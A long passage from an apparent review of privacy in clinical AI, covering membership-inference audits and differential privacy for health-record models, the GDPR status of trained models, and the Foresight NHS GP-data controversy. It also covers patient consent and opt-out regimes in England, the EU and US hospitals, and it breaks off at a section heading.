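Next-event models can also generate synthetic records of invented patients, which hospitals hope to share in place of real records. But the generator learned from real patients' records and may copy them. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compared the privacy tests reported for four well-known generators. All four developers reported a membership inference test, but the tests measured different things. One threw away the order of events before comparing patients, while another classified the closest half of all patients as members. A hospital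 can't use such results to choose the safest generator.

Stibbe and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem of the patient with the falls. Before training, the developer adds a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. Nothing about the patient's health predicts the label, so a model can only get it right consistently by memorising it. If the model gives the correct label a probability π, the patient's score is

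μ = 2π − 1

which is 0 when the model has no preference and 1 when it is certain and right. To check that the test works, they deliberately trained a small language model on just 1,000 patients for far too long. The average score was 0.969 for those patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. Given enough of a training patient's history, the model also reproduced a stretch of 100 later events almost perfectly.

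Stibbe and colleagues make clear that these numbers don't measure how much a normally trained generator leaks. The full training set would have had about 230,000 patients. The developer also has to add the labels before training, so a hospital can't use the test on a model it has bought.

### A mathematical limit on leakage

Testing can only show that particular attacks fail. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can achieve, by limiting how much one person's record can change the result of training. Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

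P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding a patient can therefore raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it was, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. Developers often set δ to about one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D include a certain patient and D′ leave her out, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "she was in the data". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. So

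true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders can detect at most 2.718 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27% of the people who were in the data. If a model were trained on 10,000 residents of a city with a million other residents, the attack would flag about 1,000 outsiders and at most 27 real members. Anyone flagged would have at most a 2.6% chance of being a member, compared with 1% before the attack.

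At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so for a false-positive rate of 0.1% the formula gives a limit of 298%. This limit is useless because no rate can exceed 100%. At the same false-positive rate, the limit is above 100% whenever ε is above 6.9. Developers who know all the training settings can calculate tighter limits, so training at ε = 8 isn't worthless, but a hospital learns very little if a vendor tells it only that ε = 8.

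To get such a guarantee, developers change how the model learns. In ordinary training, they compute a gradient for each batch of records, which is the change in the weights that would most improve the predictions. In differentially private training, they pick each batch at random and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every record. They shrink any gradient longer than a limit C, add the gradients up, and add random noise in proportion to C. For a batch of B records, the update is based on

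(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise], where the noise has standard deviation σC

Each update uses up some privacy, and the software keeps a running total of ε.

Shrinking the gradients, known as clipping, affects unusual patients most. The gradient is usually long when a model handles a case badly. If its length is 10 and the clipping limit C is 1, the record loses 90% of its influence. This protects the patient but makes it harder for the model to learn from her record. Noise also favours common conditions, because it does less damage when thousands of similar records push the weights in the same direction.

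Most medical studies apply the guarantee to each image or visit. If a woman contributes 18 mammograms, each with a guarantee of ε = 1, her overall guarantee may be as weak as ε = 18. Knolle and colleagues found that at ε = 1, the attack did better against some patients than the per-record limit allowed. They recommend calculating the guarantee per patient.

Ballyk and colleagues used differential privacy to generate synthetic records of kidney and intensive-care patients. Five kidney specialists judged the kidney profiles about as realistic as real ones, which is useful but isn't evidence of privacy. The researchers set ε between 10 and 20, where the formula above gives no useful limit. They also applied the protection only to the discriminator, the part of the system that is trained to tell real records from synthetic ones. The part that produces the final records also learns from real patients,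 so the stated ε may not cover the whole generator.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Ziller and colleagues trained image models with different amounts of protection. The first two rows of the table give a correlation score, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The last two give the overlap between the model's outline of an organ or tumour and the correct one, where 100 is perfect.

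| Task | Images | No protection | ε of a billion or more | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CT, MRI and ultrasound images | 1.3 million | 71.8 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Finding skin lesions that need immediate treatment | 10,015 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| Outlining the liver | 131 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 74.7 | 42.8 |
| Outlining liver tumours | 131 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

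With over a million training images, strict privacy protection lowered the model's score by about a tenth. With small datasets it ruined the model, and performance fell much more on tumours than on the surrounding liver. Most medical datasets are small, and Ziller and colleagues note that most of the medical algorithms approved in the United States had fewer than 1,000 training samples.

They started every model from random weights, which makes private training harder. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a better starting point helps, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. Models were again scored by AUC, this time for diagnosis. At ε = 1, models that started from random weights scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Models first trained on everyday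 photographs scored 0.67, down from 0.85 without privacy. Those first trained on other chest X-rays scored 0.82, down from 0.87. Only the models first trained on X-rays used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of their advantage.

But the X-rays used for the first round of training came from patients too, and that round had no protection. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also protected it, at ε of about 8, the final score fell to 0.77. This figure is more relevant for a hospital that wants to protect everyone whose images went into the model. They also tested low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model, but only with an unprotected first round. It recovered about half of the lost performance on the two datasets where they tried it.

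How much accuracy small groups lose is less clear. Patients aged 70 or over usually got the least accurate results in the private models. In models pretrained on chest X-rays, strict privacy lowered the AUC of the worst-served group by 0.06 and widened the gap between age groups only slightly, from 0.039 to 0.044. In models pretrained on photographs, the worst-served group lost 0.18, but the gap narrowed a little because the results got worse for everyone, so a small gap can be a bad sign. The datasets didn't record race in a form that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could use. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) concludes that researchers have studied fairness much less than accuracy.

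The same review finds that accuracy often collapses near ε = 1 but can remain clinically acceptable near ε = 10. It calls ε = 10 a strong guarantee, which is generous because that setting allows an attack's true-positive rate to be up to 22,000 times its false-positive rate.

### The case for very loose settings

Ziller and colleagues argue that developers should use differential privacy even when the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. They tested a powerful reconstruction attack in which a malicious server coordinating training across hospitals chooses the model's design and trains on one image at a time. Without protection, the attack recovered nearly every image. With differential privacy and ε set to a billion, it recovered none by their standard, and the models for skin lesions, livers and tumours were about as accurate as unprotected ones.

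This is a good argument for always adding at least a little noise, since it barely reduces accuracy, but a weak one for adding no more than that. An ε of a billion guarantees nothing, so the protection lasts only until someone invents a better attack, and a developer can't take back weights it has already published. Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their results as permission to use any setting. They also calculated that an attacker with every advantage could in theory recover up to 18% of the liver scan images at ε = 8 and 74% at ε = 20.

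Their result also concerns reconstruction, which requires recovering a whole image. Membership inference only has to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data, so it takes more noise to stop. A loose privacy setting may be reasonable for a model trained on the general population, but the developer of a model trained on patients with a single stigmatised disease should use a strict setting or limit who can query it, as Knolle and colleagues recommend. Moritz Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

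### Whether a model is itself personal data

If someone can extract a patient's data from a model, the model may itself be personal data under the GDPR. Whoever holds the model would then need a legal basis for holding it, and patients might be able to demand that their data be removed from it, which is technically difficult. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* reports. Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, using the developer's documentation.

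According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone will extract personal data from it, either directly or through queries. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that the assessment should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A hospital that lets only its own doctors use a model must therefore still consider what would happen if the weights leaked.

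The Board's opinion doesn't cover special categories of data, which include health data. The definition of anonymous data is the same for all kinds of data, so the test presumably applies to clinical models, but the Board didn't explain how the stricter rules on health data affect them. An average attack score shouldn't be enough to pass the test, because the law protects each person and the average can hide the few who are badly exposed. Whether a model is anonymous may also depend on who holds it. Under the Court of Justice's later ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, the same model might be personal data for a hospital that still has the training records but not for another clinic with no reasonable way to identify anyone.

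The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and runs large genetic databases, chose a simpler rule in March 2025 for controlled-access genomic data. Researchers can use these data only after NIH approves their application. WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that they also need approval before training a generative model on the data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) bars them from sharing the resulting model or its parameters, and from keeping the model after the project closes.

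NIH imposed the ban because generative models may memorise and leak the data. The ban avoids having to judge each model, but it also prevents researchers from sharing a model with a strong privacy guarantee. It names only generative models, even though Knolle and colleagues' attacks worked on classifiers. NIH described the ban as a temporary pause and asked the public how to protect the data during development, retention and sharing. In December, it proposed a common policy for all its controlled-access data from human participants and again asked for comments (NIH, 2025).

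## Whether training a model fits the purpose for which records were collected

NIH restricted generative models because they might leak, but a developer can break the law even with a model that leaks nothing if it trains the model on records that people provided for some other reason. Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose and may not then use them for an incompatible one. A hospital that asks for a patient's phone number to arrange her operation may also use it to remind her of a check-up, but may not pass it to a company that sells stairlifts.

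In less obvious cases, the controller has to consider how close the new purpose is to the old one, what patients would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use might affect people, and what safeguards are in place. A hospital that wanted to train a commercial model on its patients' records would often struggle to pass this test, since health data are very sensitive and few patients expect such a use. But the GDPR makes a large exception for scientific research, which it treats as compatible with the original purpose as long as the controller has appropriate safeguards. Developers therefore have a strong reason to describe their work as research.

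### When building a model counts as research

The GDPR does not define scientific research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) proposed six factors for recognising it in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The EDPB invited comments on the guidelines until 25 June, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). Under the proposed factors, a research project has a methodical plan, follows the ethical standards of its field and aims for results that others can check and criticise. Its researchers are qualified and free to choose their methods and publish. The project aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and has the potential to find something new or apply existing knowledge in a new way. The EDPB presumes that a project meeting all six factors is research. If a project misses one, the controller has to show why it should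 still count as research.

A company can pass this test even if it hopes to profit from the results. The EDPB gives the example of a start-up that works with a university to study bias in generative AI, under ethical review, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses customers' purchases to plan its marketing is the EDPB's example of one that fails.

Much of clinical AI falls between these two examples. Suppose a company trains a sepsis model on hospital records, submits its plan to an ethics committee and publishes the accuracy results, but keeps the weights secret. The training probably qualifies as research, because the EDPB accepts that trade secrets can limit what researchers share. The company has a weaker case two years later, when its engineers retrain the model on newer records to keep the product up to date, because they have no hypothesis to test and will probably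 publish nothing.

Even for genuine research, the exception removes only the compatibility test. The controller still needs a legal basis for using the data, although it can often keep the one it already had. For health data, it also needs either a law that authorises the research or the patient's explicit consent. One such law, the European Health Data Space Regulation, includes training health algorithms among the purposes for which an access body may issue a permit.

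British law is at least as generous to companies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks for signs of scientific research, such as a hypothesis, ethics committee approval, peer review and a commitment to publish. These resemble the EDPB's factors, so the sepsis company would probably get the same answer in the UK as in France.

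### Whether a general-purpose model has a purpose

The risk score for 15 cancers that Hippisley-Cox and Coupland built has an obvious purpose, but it is harder to name one for a model that predicts every kind of event in a patient's record. *Foresight* (2022) describes an early model of this type. Researchers at University College London and King's College London later trained a much larger version on national records. Their poster, *Foresight-SDE*, reports a vocabulary of 40,000 codes and 13 billion events from 51 million patients. The uses they suggest include forecasting demand for services, predicting individual patients' risks and imitating clinical trials. The project's entry in a public register run by HDR UK (Health Data Research UK, a charity that promotes research on health records) also mentions virtual screening and the government's ambition to have its own "UK Sovereign foundation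 models".

The argument against a general-purpose model is that a stated purpose must exclude some uses. A patient might be glad to help a hospital forecast how many beds it needs, but object to a model that selects her for screening. If the stated purpose is to build a model that can do both and much else, she can't tell what she is contributing to. A purpose this broad also weakens other protections. The GDPR requires controllers to use only the data they need and, generally, to keep them only as long as they need them. If the purpose is to predict any outcome, every record is needed indefinitely.

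Supporters can reply that a research programme is itself a purpose. The EDPB accepts that exploratory research may have an objective instead of a hypothesis. It also accepts research databases that hold personal data for future projects, provided they serve a specific area of research and have rules on who gets access. Patients can give broad consent to an area of research. Researchers often can't know which predictions will work until they have trained the model. There is also no obvious number of diseases at which a purpose becomes too vague, since adding one more cancer to a model that predicts 15 would hardly make its purpose less specific.

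A research purpose can cover training a model as an experiment, if the area of research is defined narrowly enough to exclude something. It doesn't cover every later use of the finished model. A hospital that wants to use the model to plan its beds or choose patients for screening needs to justify that new use separately. The boundary was unusually clear for Foresight, because the GP records in its national version could legally be used only for purposes related to COVID-19.

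### Foresight and the pandemic records

In 2020 the NHS began collecting GP records from across England to help it respond to the pandemic. According to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the collection holds the entire coded GP history (such as diagnoses and prescriptions, but not doctors' free text) of every patient who has not opted out of sharing it. The legal direction behind the collection allowed the NHS to use the records only for COVID-19 purposes.

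The Foresight team got access to the data through a COVID-19 research consortium run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, and trained the model inside NHS England's secure data environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered about 57 million people and describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. When the team announced the project in May 2025, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in it, gave hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict. King's College London stressed that the model and the data stayed under NHS control.

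GPs are data controllers for their patients' records, and their representatives said they had not known about the project. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. The committee's members said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, though they did not claim that anyone had leaked records. The college's chair wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

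NHS England replied that patient privacy was central to the project and that it had strict controls to keep the data secure. It nevertheless paused Foresight at the start of June while its data protection officer carried out a review. Its reply mostly addressed security rather than the GPs' question about purpose.

The records were pseudonymised, with each person's history linked together, although the science secretary called them anonymous in the announcement. Purpose limitation would not have applied if they had been anonymous. ZME Science reports that Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, accepted that nobody could completely rule out a person being identified in such rich data. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential writes that the health department, the ICO and the researchers all now agree that the data are personal.

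### Whether it was a COVID-19 project

There is a reasonable case that training Foresight fit the purpose of COVID-19 research. The pandemic delayed diagnoses and operations, and infection can affect the heart and other organs long afterwards. A model of these indirect effects needs people's whole histories, including illnesses with no obvious connection to the virus. The team tested Foresight on both direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes.

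Almost any illness since 2020 could be an indirect outcome of the pandemic, so a limit that includes indirect outcomes excludes very little. Virtual screening and simulated drug trials are also hard to describe as pandemic research. The tests the team ran seem to fit the limit better than the team's advertised ambitions do.

In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential calls COVID-19 a "fig leaf" and says that those responsible hastily added the caveat after the scandal broke. The second claim goes too far, because Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported on 8 May 2025, weeks before the pause, that the model was limited to COVID-19 research. The team had evidently disclosed the limit, even if it did not emphasise it.

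medConfidential has better evidence about how the project got its approval. NHS England's stated policy was that a professional group including GPs would review any application to use GP data. In its complaint to the ICO of July 2025, medConfidential reports that it found no mention of the model in the minutes of that group or of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data. The GPs' group had discussed the consortium's overall application in 2020 and 2021, but medConfidential dates the start of Foresight to 2023. By then an HDR UK board was deciding on individual projects under the consortium's existing agreement. HDR UK's published procedure gave the board the power to approve or reject them.

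GPs had reviewed a pandemic research programme, and another body then decided that a national AI model fell within it. This shows a practical weakness in the argument that a research programme can be a purpose. A programme with a broad purpose can gradually expand unless somebody independent checks each project against that purpose.

According to medConfidential's reading of the minutes, NHS England ended this arrangement in June 2025 and sent HDR UK's pending projects to the Advisory Group for Data, which at first did not support most of them. The group later considered eight revised projects and warned that their published results "would need to flow from COVID-19 purposes". Foresight never went before the group, so this does not prove that the group would have rejected it.

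### The regulator's findings and the team's preprint

The ICO looked into the project after a complaint from the British Medical Association. Its report does not seem to be public, and the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The findings are therefore known mainly from medConfidential, which had also complained to the ICO and is far from neutral.

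According to medConfidential, the ICO decided that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which ended the complaint against HDR UK. The ICO also found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. But it accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project because NHS England did, and NHS England had relied on HDR UK's assurance. If this account is accurate, the ICO decided who was responsible without independently testing whether the training fitted the purpose.

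In August 2026 the team published a preprint about the model. According to a passage quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions before the pause, including one on the full dataset, and had calculated summary measures of how well these versions predicted COVID-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to export the results, which therefore had not gone through output checking.

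medConfidential takes this to mean that no checked results supported the claims made at the launch. That criticism is fair to NHS England's case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", but less fair to the announcement, which mostly described what the model could one day do.

medConfidential also argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO. The preprint gives an HDR UK address for people seeking access to the data and credits one of its authors with coordinating approvals. Neither detail shows much, because an organisation can handle applications for a controller without deciding them. The procedure that let HDR UK's board approve projects is stronger evidence that it was making a controller's decisions.

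If no results left the environment, the project put patients at little risk of exposure. But the team had already used the patients' records by training the model on them. NHS England still describes Foresight as paused, and medConfidential wrote in 2026 that nobody had submitted it for approval.

### A new purpose for the same GP records

In February 2026 the health secretary changed what NHS England may do with the pandemic GP records. Gray (2026) told NHS England's board in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* that the health secretary had acted mainly under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England calls the change "a new purpose for using data which is already being collected". The *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) allow it to pass GP records to approved studies whose participants have explicitly consented. A separate route covers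 adults who lack the capacity to decide.

HDR UK (2026) welcomed the change because GP records contain the earliest signs of many diseases. It expects the change to affect participants in three large research programmes first: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England. According to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*, GPs' representatives had doubted that the draft's limit to consenting patients would hold in practice and had feared a loss of trust.

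medConfidential (2026) went further and told patients that the minister could now reuse their GP data however he wished. The directions do not allow that, since they cover only people who agreed to join a study, or for whom someone else properly decided. medConfidential does have a point about the original promise, though. The NHS collected these records for the pandemic only, and a minister was able to add another purpose without collecting anything new. A later minister could add a third.

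The directions do not authorise Foresight either. Most of the 57 million people in its training data never joined one of these studies, so the team would still have to show that the model serves a COVID-19 purpose or persuade a minister to issue another direction.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

An earlier British case shows that a hospital can misjudge whether a use of records fits the purpose for which they were collected, even when it isn't training a model. From 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts staff to acute kidney injury. The trust argued that sharing the records was part of caring for patients. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, because it had not properly told patients about the tests and they would not have expected them.

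The contract barred DeepMind from sharing the records with Google, its parent company, and from analysing them with AI, according to *Google deepmind royal free 2015 data deal ico ruling illegal*, techyes' repost of an article from The Verge. These restrictions addressed many people's fears about the deal, but they did not make the testing lawful. DeepMind admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data".

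Foresight met the same kind of objection as Streams, although its technical protection was much stronger because researchers could not take the records away. Security determines who can see the data and what can leave, but not whether the use was allowed. medConfidential reports that HDR UK has since applied to move its work to a smaller secure environment in Wales. The limit on what the GP records can be used for would still apply if they were moved there too.

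## Consent and the right to opt out

The 2026 directions on England's pandemic GP records mostly cover people who explicitly agreed to join a study. How much say this gives them over model training depends on what they agreed to.

With specific consent, a patient agrees to one named project, such as training a sepsis model at her hospital. With broad consent, she agrees to a whole area, such as medical research, and lets a committee choose the projects. Dynamic consent gives her an online account where researchers describe each new project, and she can accept, refuse or change her mind. Under an opt-out, the hospital may use her record unless she objects. Under the GDPR, silence isn't consent, so a hospital that relies on an opt-out needs another legal basis.

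### Consent in ethics and in law

Ethics committees value consent because it gives people a chance to refuse. In data protection law, consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data, and a hospital can often rely on another, such as a task in the public interest, if it also meets the extra conditions for health data. An ethics committee may therefore require consent for a study that has a different legal basis.

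If a patient withdraws consent that was the legal basis for using her data, the controller has to stop using them and usually has to delete them, with some exceptions for research. If consent was only an ethical safeguard, the result depends on what the researchers promised her and whether she has a separate right to object.

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space gives patients a right to opt out instead of making consent the basis for sharing their records. Hospitals will have a legal duty to hand over records when an access body asks for them, and national ethical rules on consent can't override that duty, according to the regulation's preamble. The developer needs its own legal basis for using the records.

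### Whether the argument for consent holds for model training

The case for asking patients before using their records begins with autonomy. Patients told their doctors things in confidence in order to be treated, so they should decide whether anyone uses that information for something else. To make that decision meaningfully, they need to know what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse or change their minds later. If this argument is right, a hospital should train a model only on the records of patients who knowingly agreed.

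Critics of the autonomy argument point out that training on a patient's record, unlike surgery, doesn't touch the patient, and that one record among millions rarely changes the model. Patients may also benefit from models trained on other people's records, which gives them some reason to contribute. But a breach of confidence can be wrong without causing harm, as when a doctor reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity. Autonomy is a good reason to let patients refuse, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone who never answered a letter asking for consent.

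The requirement that consent be informed is harder to meet. Nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses for patients in advance, because developers can fine-tune it for new tasks after the main training, as the NYU team did with Lang1. A hospital can still tell patients who will hold the model's weights, whether a company may sell the model, which uses are banned and who will decide on new ones. Patients would then be agreeing to a set of rules, and their consent would mean little if those rules were not enforced.

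Patients have nearly complete control over the use of their records before training, since a hospital can leave out the record of anyone who refuses, but much less afterwards. Dynamic consent does more to inform patients than to give them control, because a patient can refuse the second project but can't easily take her record out of the first project's model. A hospital that runs 40 projects a year also has to send each patient 40 requests, and many people will stop answering. The hospital then has to decide whether silence means yes or no, which dynamic consent was supposed to make unnecessary.

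### Broad consent with oversight

Defenders of broad consent argue that people often choose to delegate decisions. A patient may not care whether researchers study kidneys or lungs, but may care a lot about who profits and who checks the work. If she is happy to let a committee choose the projects, requiring her to approve each one doesn't obviously respect her autonomy more.

Critics reply that nobody can be informed about a use that doesn't exist yet, and that the patient didn't choose the committee. The second objection is more serious in practice. The Foresight project went ahead under an approved research programme without the review by GPs that NHS England's policy had promised. Delegating decisions to a committee protects patients only if the committee reviews every project and sometimes rejects one.

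Germany's Medical Informatics Initiative, a publicly funded network of university hospitals, has a standard form for broad consent, which the country's data protection authorities accepted in 2020. Patients agree to the use of their data for medical research, including by companies, without knowing the individual projects. They decide separately about their hospital records, their insurance data, their tissue samples and whether researchers may contact them again.

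The form allows hospitals to collect new data for five years after the patient signs, and to store and use what they have collected for 30 years. An ethics committee reviews each project, a hospital committee decides on access to the data, and the network publishes a register of projects. Patients may withdraw at any time. The hospital then deletes or anonymises the stored data, but can't undo completed analyses.

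This is a reasonable answer to the problem of unknown uses, because patients can look up what researchers are doing and withdraw if they dislike it. The two time limits suit model training less well. A patient who signed early in 2021 no longer contributes new records unless she signs again, so a model that needs long histories will lack her recent ones. Developers can still train on her older records until about 2051, using methods that nobody could have described to her when she signed.

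Since 2024, Germany's Health Data Use Act has let hospitals use their own treatment records for research without patients' consent. Sharing those records with others is much more restricted.

### England's two opt-outs

Patients in England have two main ways to opt out. A Type 1 opt-out, registered with a GP, stops the practice from sharing a patient's identifiable records for purposes other than her care. The National Data Opt-out applies across the health and care system, and patients can set or reverse it online. The government introduced it in 2018 after a review by Fiona Caldicott. According to Understanding Patient Data, which works on public engagement with health data, people often don't understand the difference between the two.

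Health department officials confirm in NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026) that the National Data Opt-out applies only to confidential patient information, meaning data that identify the patient. They said that whether it also covers pseudonymised data depends on guidance from the ICO. Developers of large models usually work with pseudonymised data, so for them this is the most important case.

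The Type 1 opt-out can be more effective because it stops the GP practice from sending the record at all, whether or not the data would later be pseudonymised. The pandemic collection used for Foresight left out the GP records of patients who had opted out this way. But a Type 1 opt-out doesn't cover hospital records. A patient who wants to stay out of a national model therefore has to register both opt-outs, and even then the developer may be able to use her pseudonymised hospital records.

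The National Data Opt-out doesn't apply when a patient has agreed to join a particular study, when the law requires disclosure, or when the health service needs the data to control an infectious disease. It also doesn't cover the national registers of cancer, rare diseases and congenital anomalies, so data from a patient who opts out could still be used to train a cancer model. Understanding Patient Data reports that ministers have made a growing number of further exceptions.

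An opt-out may also affect only new data. According to Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, after either kind of opt-out, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a research database of GP records, receives no new data about the patient. This stops the patient's record from growing but does not itself remove it.

The opt-out is also all or nothing, so a patient can't allow a university to study her illness while refusing a company that wants to build a product. The government is reviewing the system and may offer more specific choices. Including patients by default may be workable, but the public panel warned officials not to assume that everyone who hasn't opted out has knowingly chosen to stay in, since many people may never have heard of the option.

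### What the Health Bill would change

The Health Bill would create a single patient record for everyone in England. It had its second reading in the House of Lords on 13 October, according to The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) still described it as a bill on 1 December.

The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), explains that the bill provides no new legal route for research, so researchers could use the single record only if they already had a separate legal basis. It doesn't mention opt-outs. The campaign group medConfidential points out in its *Bulletin, 22nd May 2026* (2026) that patients would have no right to opt out of the single record itself. The group also reads one clause as appearing to remove the opt-out from research.

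That second reading is uncertain, and the fact sheet doesn't settle it. The fact sheet promises to keep the existing legal bases for sharing data, but the National Data Opt-out limits sharing. The opt-out rests on a ministerial direction, not an Act of Parliament, so a later minister could weaken it without breaking that promise. medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) proposes an amendment that would close this gap by writing the opt-out into law.

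The bill could also weaken the Type 1 opt-out without abolishing it. According to Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*, the health secretary would be able to compel all parts of the NHS, including GPs, to disclose data for the single record. A Type 1 opt-out doesn't stop sharing for care, so the GP would presumably have to send the record. Later use of the record for research would then depend on national rules, and the practice could no longer withhold it.

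Pulse reports that GP leaders have responded by reminding patients about the National Data Opt-out. Under the current rules, the opt-out wouldn't keep a patient out of the single record, and it might not stop a developer from using a pseudonymised copy.

### The European opt-out

Article 71 of the European Health Data Space Regulation gives everyone the right to opt out of secondary use of their health data at any time, without giving a reason, and to reverse the decision. The secondary-use provisions are due to apply from March 2029. Each member state must provide an opt-out mechanism that is accessible and easy to understand, and must explain the benefits and drawbacks of opting out. Data protection authorities enforce the right and can impose fines as large as those under the GDPR.

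*D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) gives non-binding advice on how to run the system. A country may use one central register or several, and may let people exclude only some kinds of data or use. An opt-out in one country has no effect in another, so someone treated in Belgium and France needs to object in both. An opt-out also doesn't cover research outside the new system, such as a cancer registry study under a national law, unless that country chooses to link the two.

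Unlike the English opt-out, the European one covers pseudonymised data, as long as someone can still find the patient's record in the dataset. It doesn't cover anonymous data. A registry that no longer needs to know who its patients are and has destroyed the key to its codes doesn't have to collect identifying details again just to honour an objection.

An opt-out applies only to data permits issued after the patient objects. Suppose an access body issues a ten-year permit on 1 June 2030 and a patient opts out on 2 June. The developer may keep using her record until 2040. The access body can extend a permit once, by up to ten more years, and the regulation doesn't specify whether an extension counts as a new permit. If an extension doesn't count, her objection could take 20 years to have its full effect. The rule keeps researchers from losing data halfway through a study, but the delay seems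 hard to justify for a developer that keeps retraining a commercial product.

Member states may also pass laws that override the opt-out. An applicant for the data must be a public body or EU institution working in public health, or another organisation that carries out public health tasks or acts for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or scientific research "for important reasons of public interest", and must have no other timely and effective way to get them. It must also justify the override in its application. The national law must include specific protections for patients.

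These conditions would stop a company from overriding opt-outs to build its own product, but they might not stop one that a health ministry had commissioned to train a model for a rare disease. The regulation's preamble gives rare diseases as an example of important research. There is a stronger case for overriding opt-outs for such a model than for most, because a few missing patients can make a large difference. But patients who had opted out would probably be surprised to learn that a contractor had trained on their records anyway.

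### Trying to opt out at an American hospital

A right to refuse is of little use if patients can't find out how to exercise it. In *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (The Markup, October 2026), Alex Rosenblat of the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters describes registering as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven US states and spending hundreds of hours on their consent forms and privacy policies.

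Her main example is University Hospitals in Ohio, where she wanted a second opinion. The terms allowed the hospital to share her records through Epic's Care Everywhere network and a regional exchange called CliniSync. They also let it own any photographs and recordings of her and use them for any lawful purpose. She was told she could refuse each of these, but to find out how, she had to go through 26 steps, use a notary and fly to Las Vegas. Forms and websites lacked basic contact details, customer service didn't respond and some employees gave her wrong information. The hospital still won't follow its policy of letting patients refuse photographs and recordings.

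Rosenblat had already investigated another clinic's form. The Markup (2026) reported in May that the clinic's privacy notice promised a way to say no, but didn't link to the opt-out form and ended with a single choice, "I accept". Patients can also lack a real choice when a clinic asks for their consent. A Boston doctor told Rosenblat that a speech clinic refused to see her child unless she let it record the sessions and use them for training. The clinic doesn't seem to have explained what kind of training it meant, but even if it had, a parent who has to sign to get an appointment isn't choosing freely.

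Rosenblat's Ohio case shows that a hospital can formally offer an opt-out that hardly anyone could use. Few patients have a researcher's patience, and a sick patient is likely to give up much sooner. The case concerns the exchange of records and the use of images, not model training, and one reporter's experience can't show how often patients fail to opt out. A simple way for regulators to check would be to send people to opt out and count how many succeed.

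Even an effective opt-out may not apply to older data. UR Medicine's *Care Everywhere Refusal ("Opt-out")*, a form that patients of the New York health system must mail in, states that data already shared "will not be removed".

### What happens to a model when a patient withdraws

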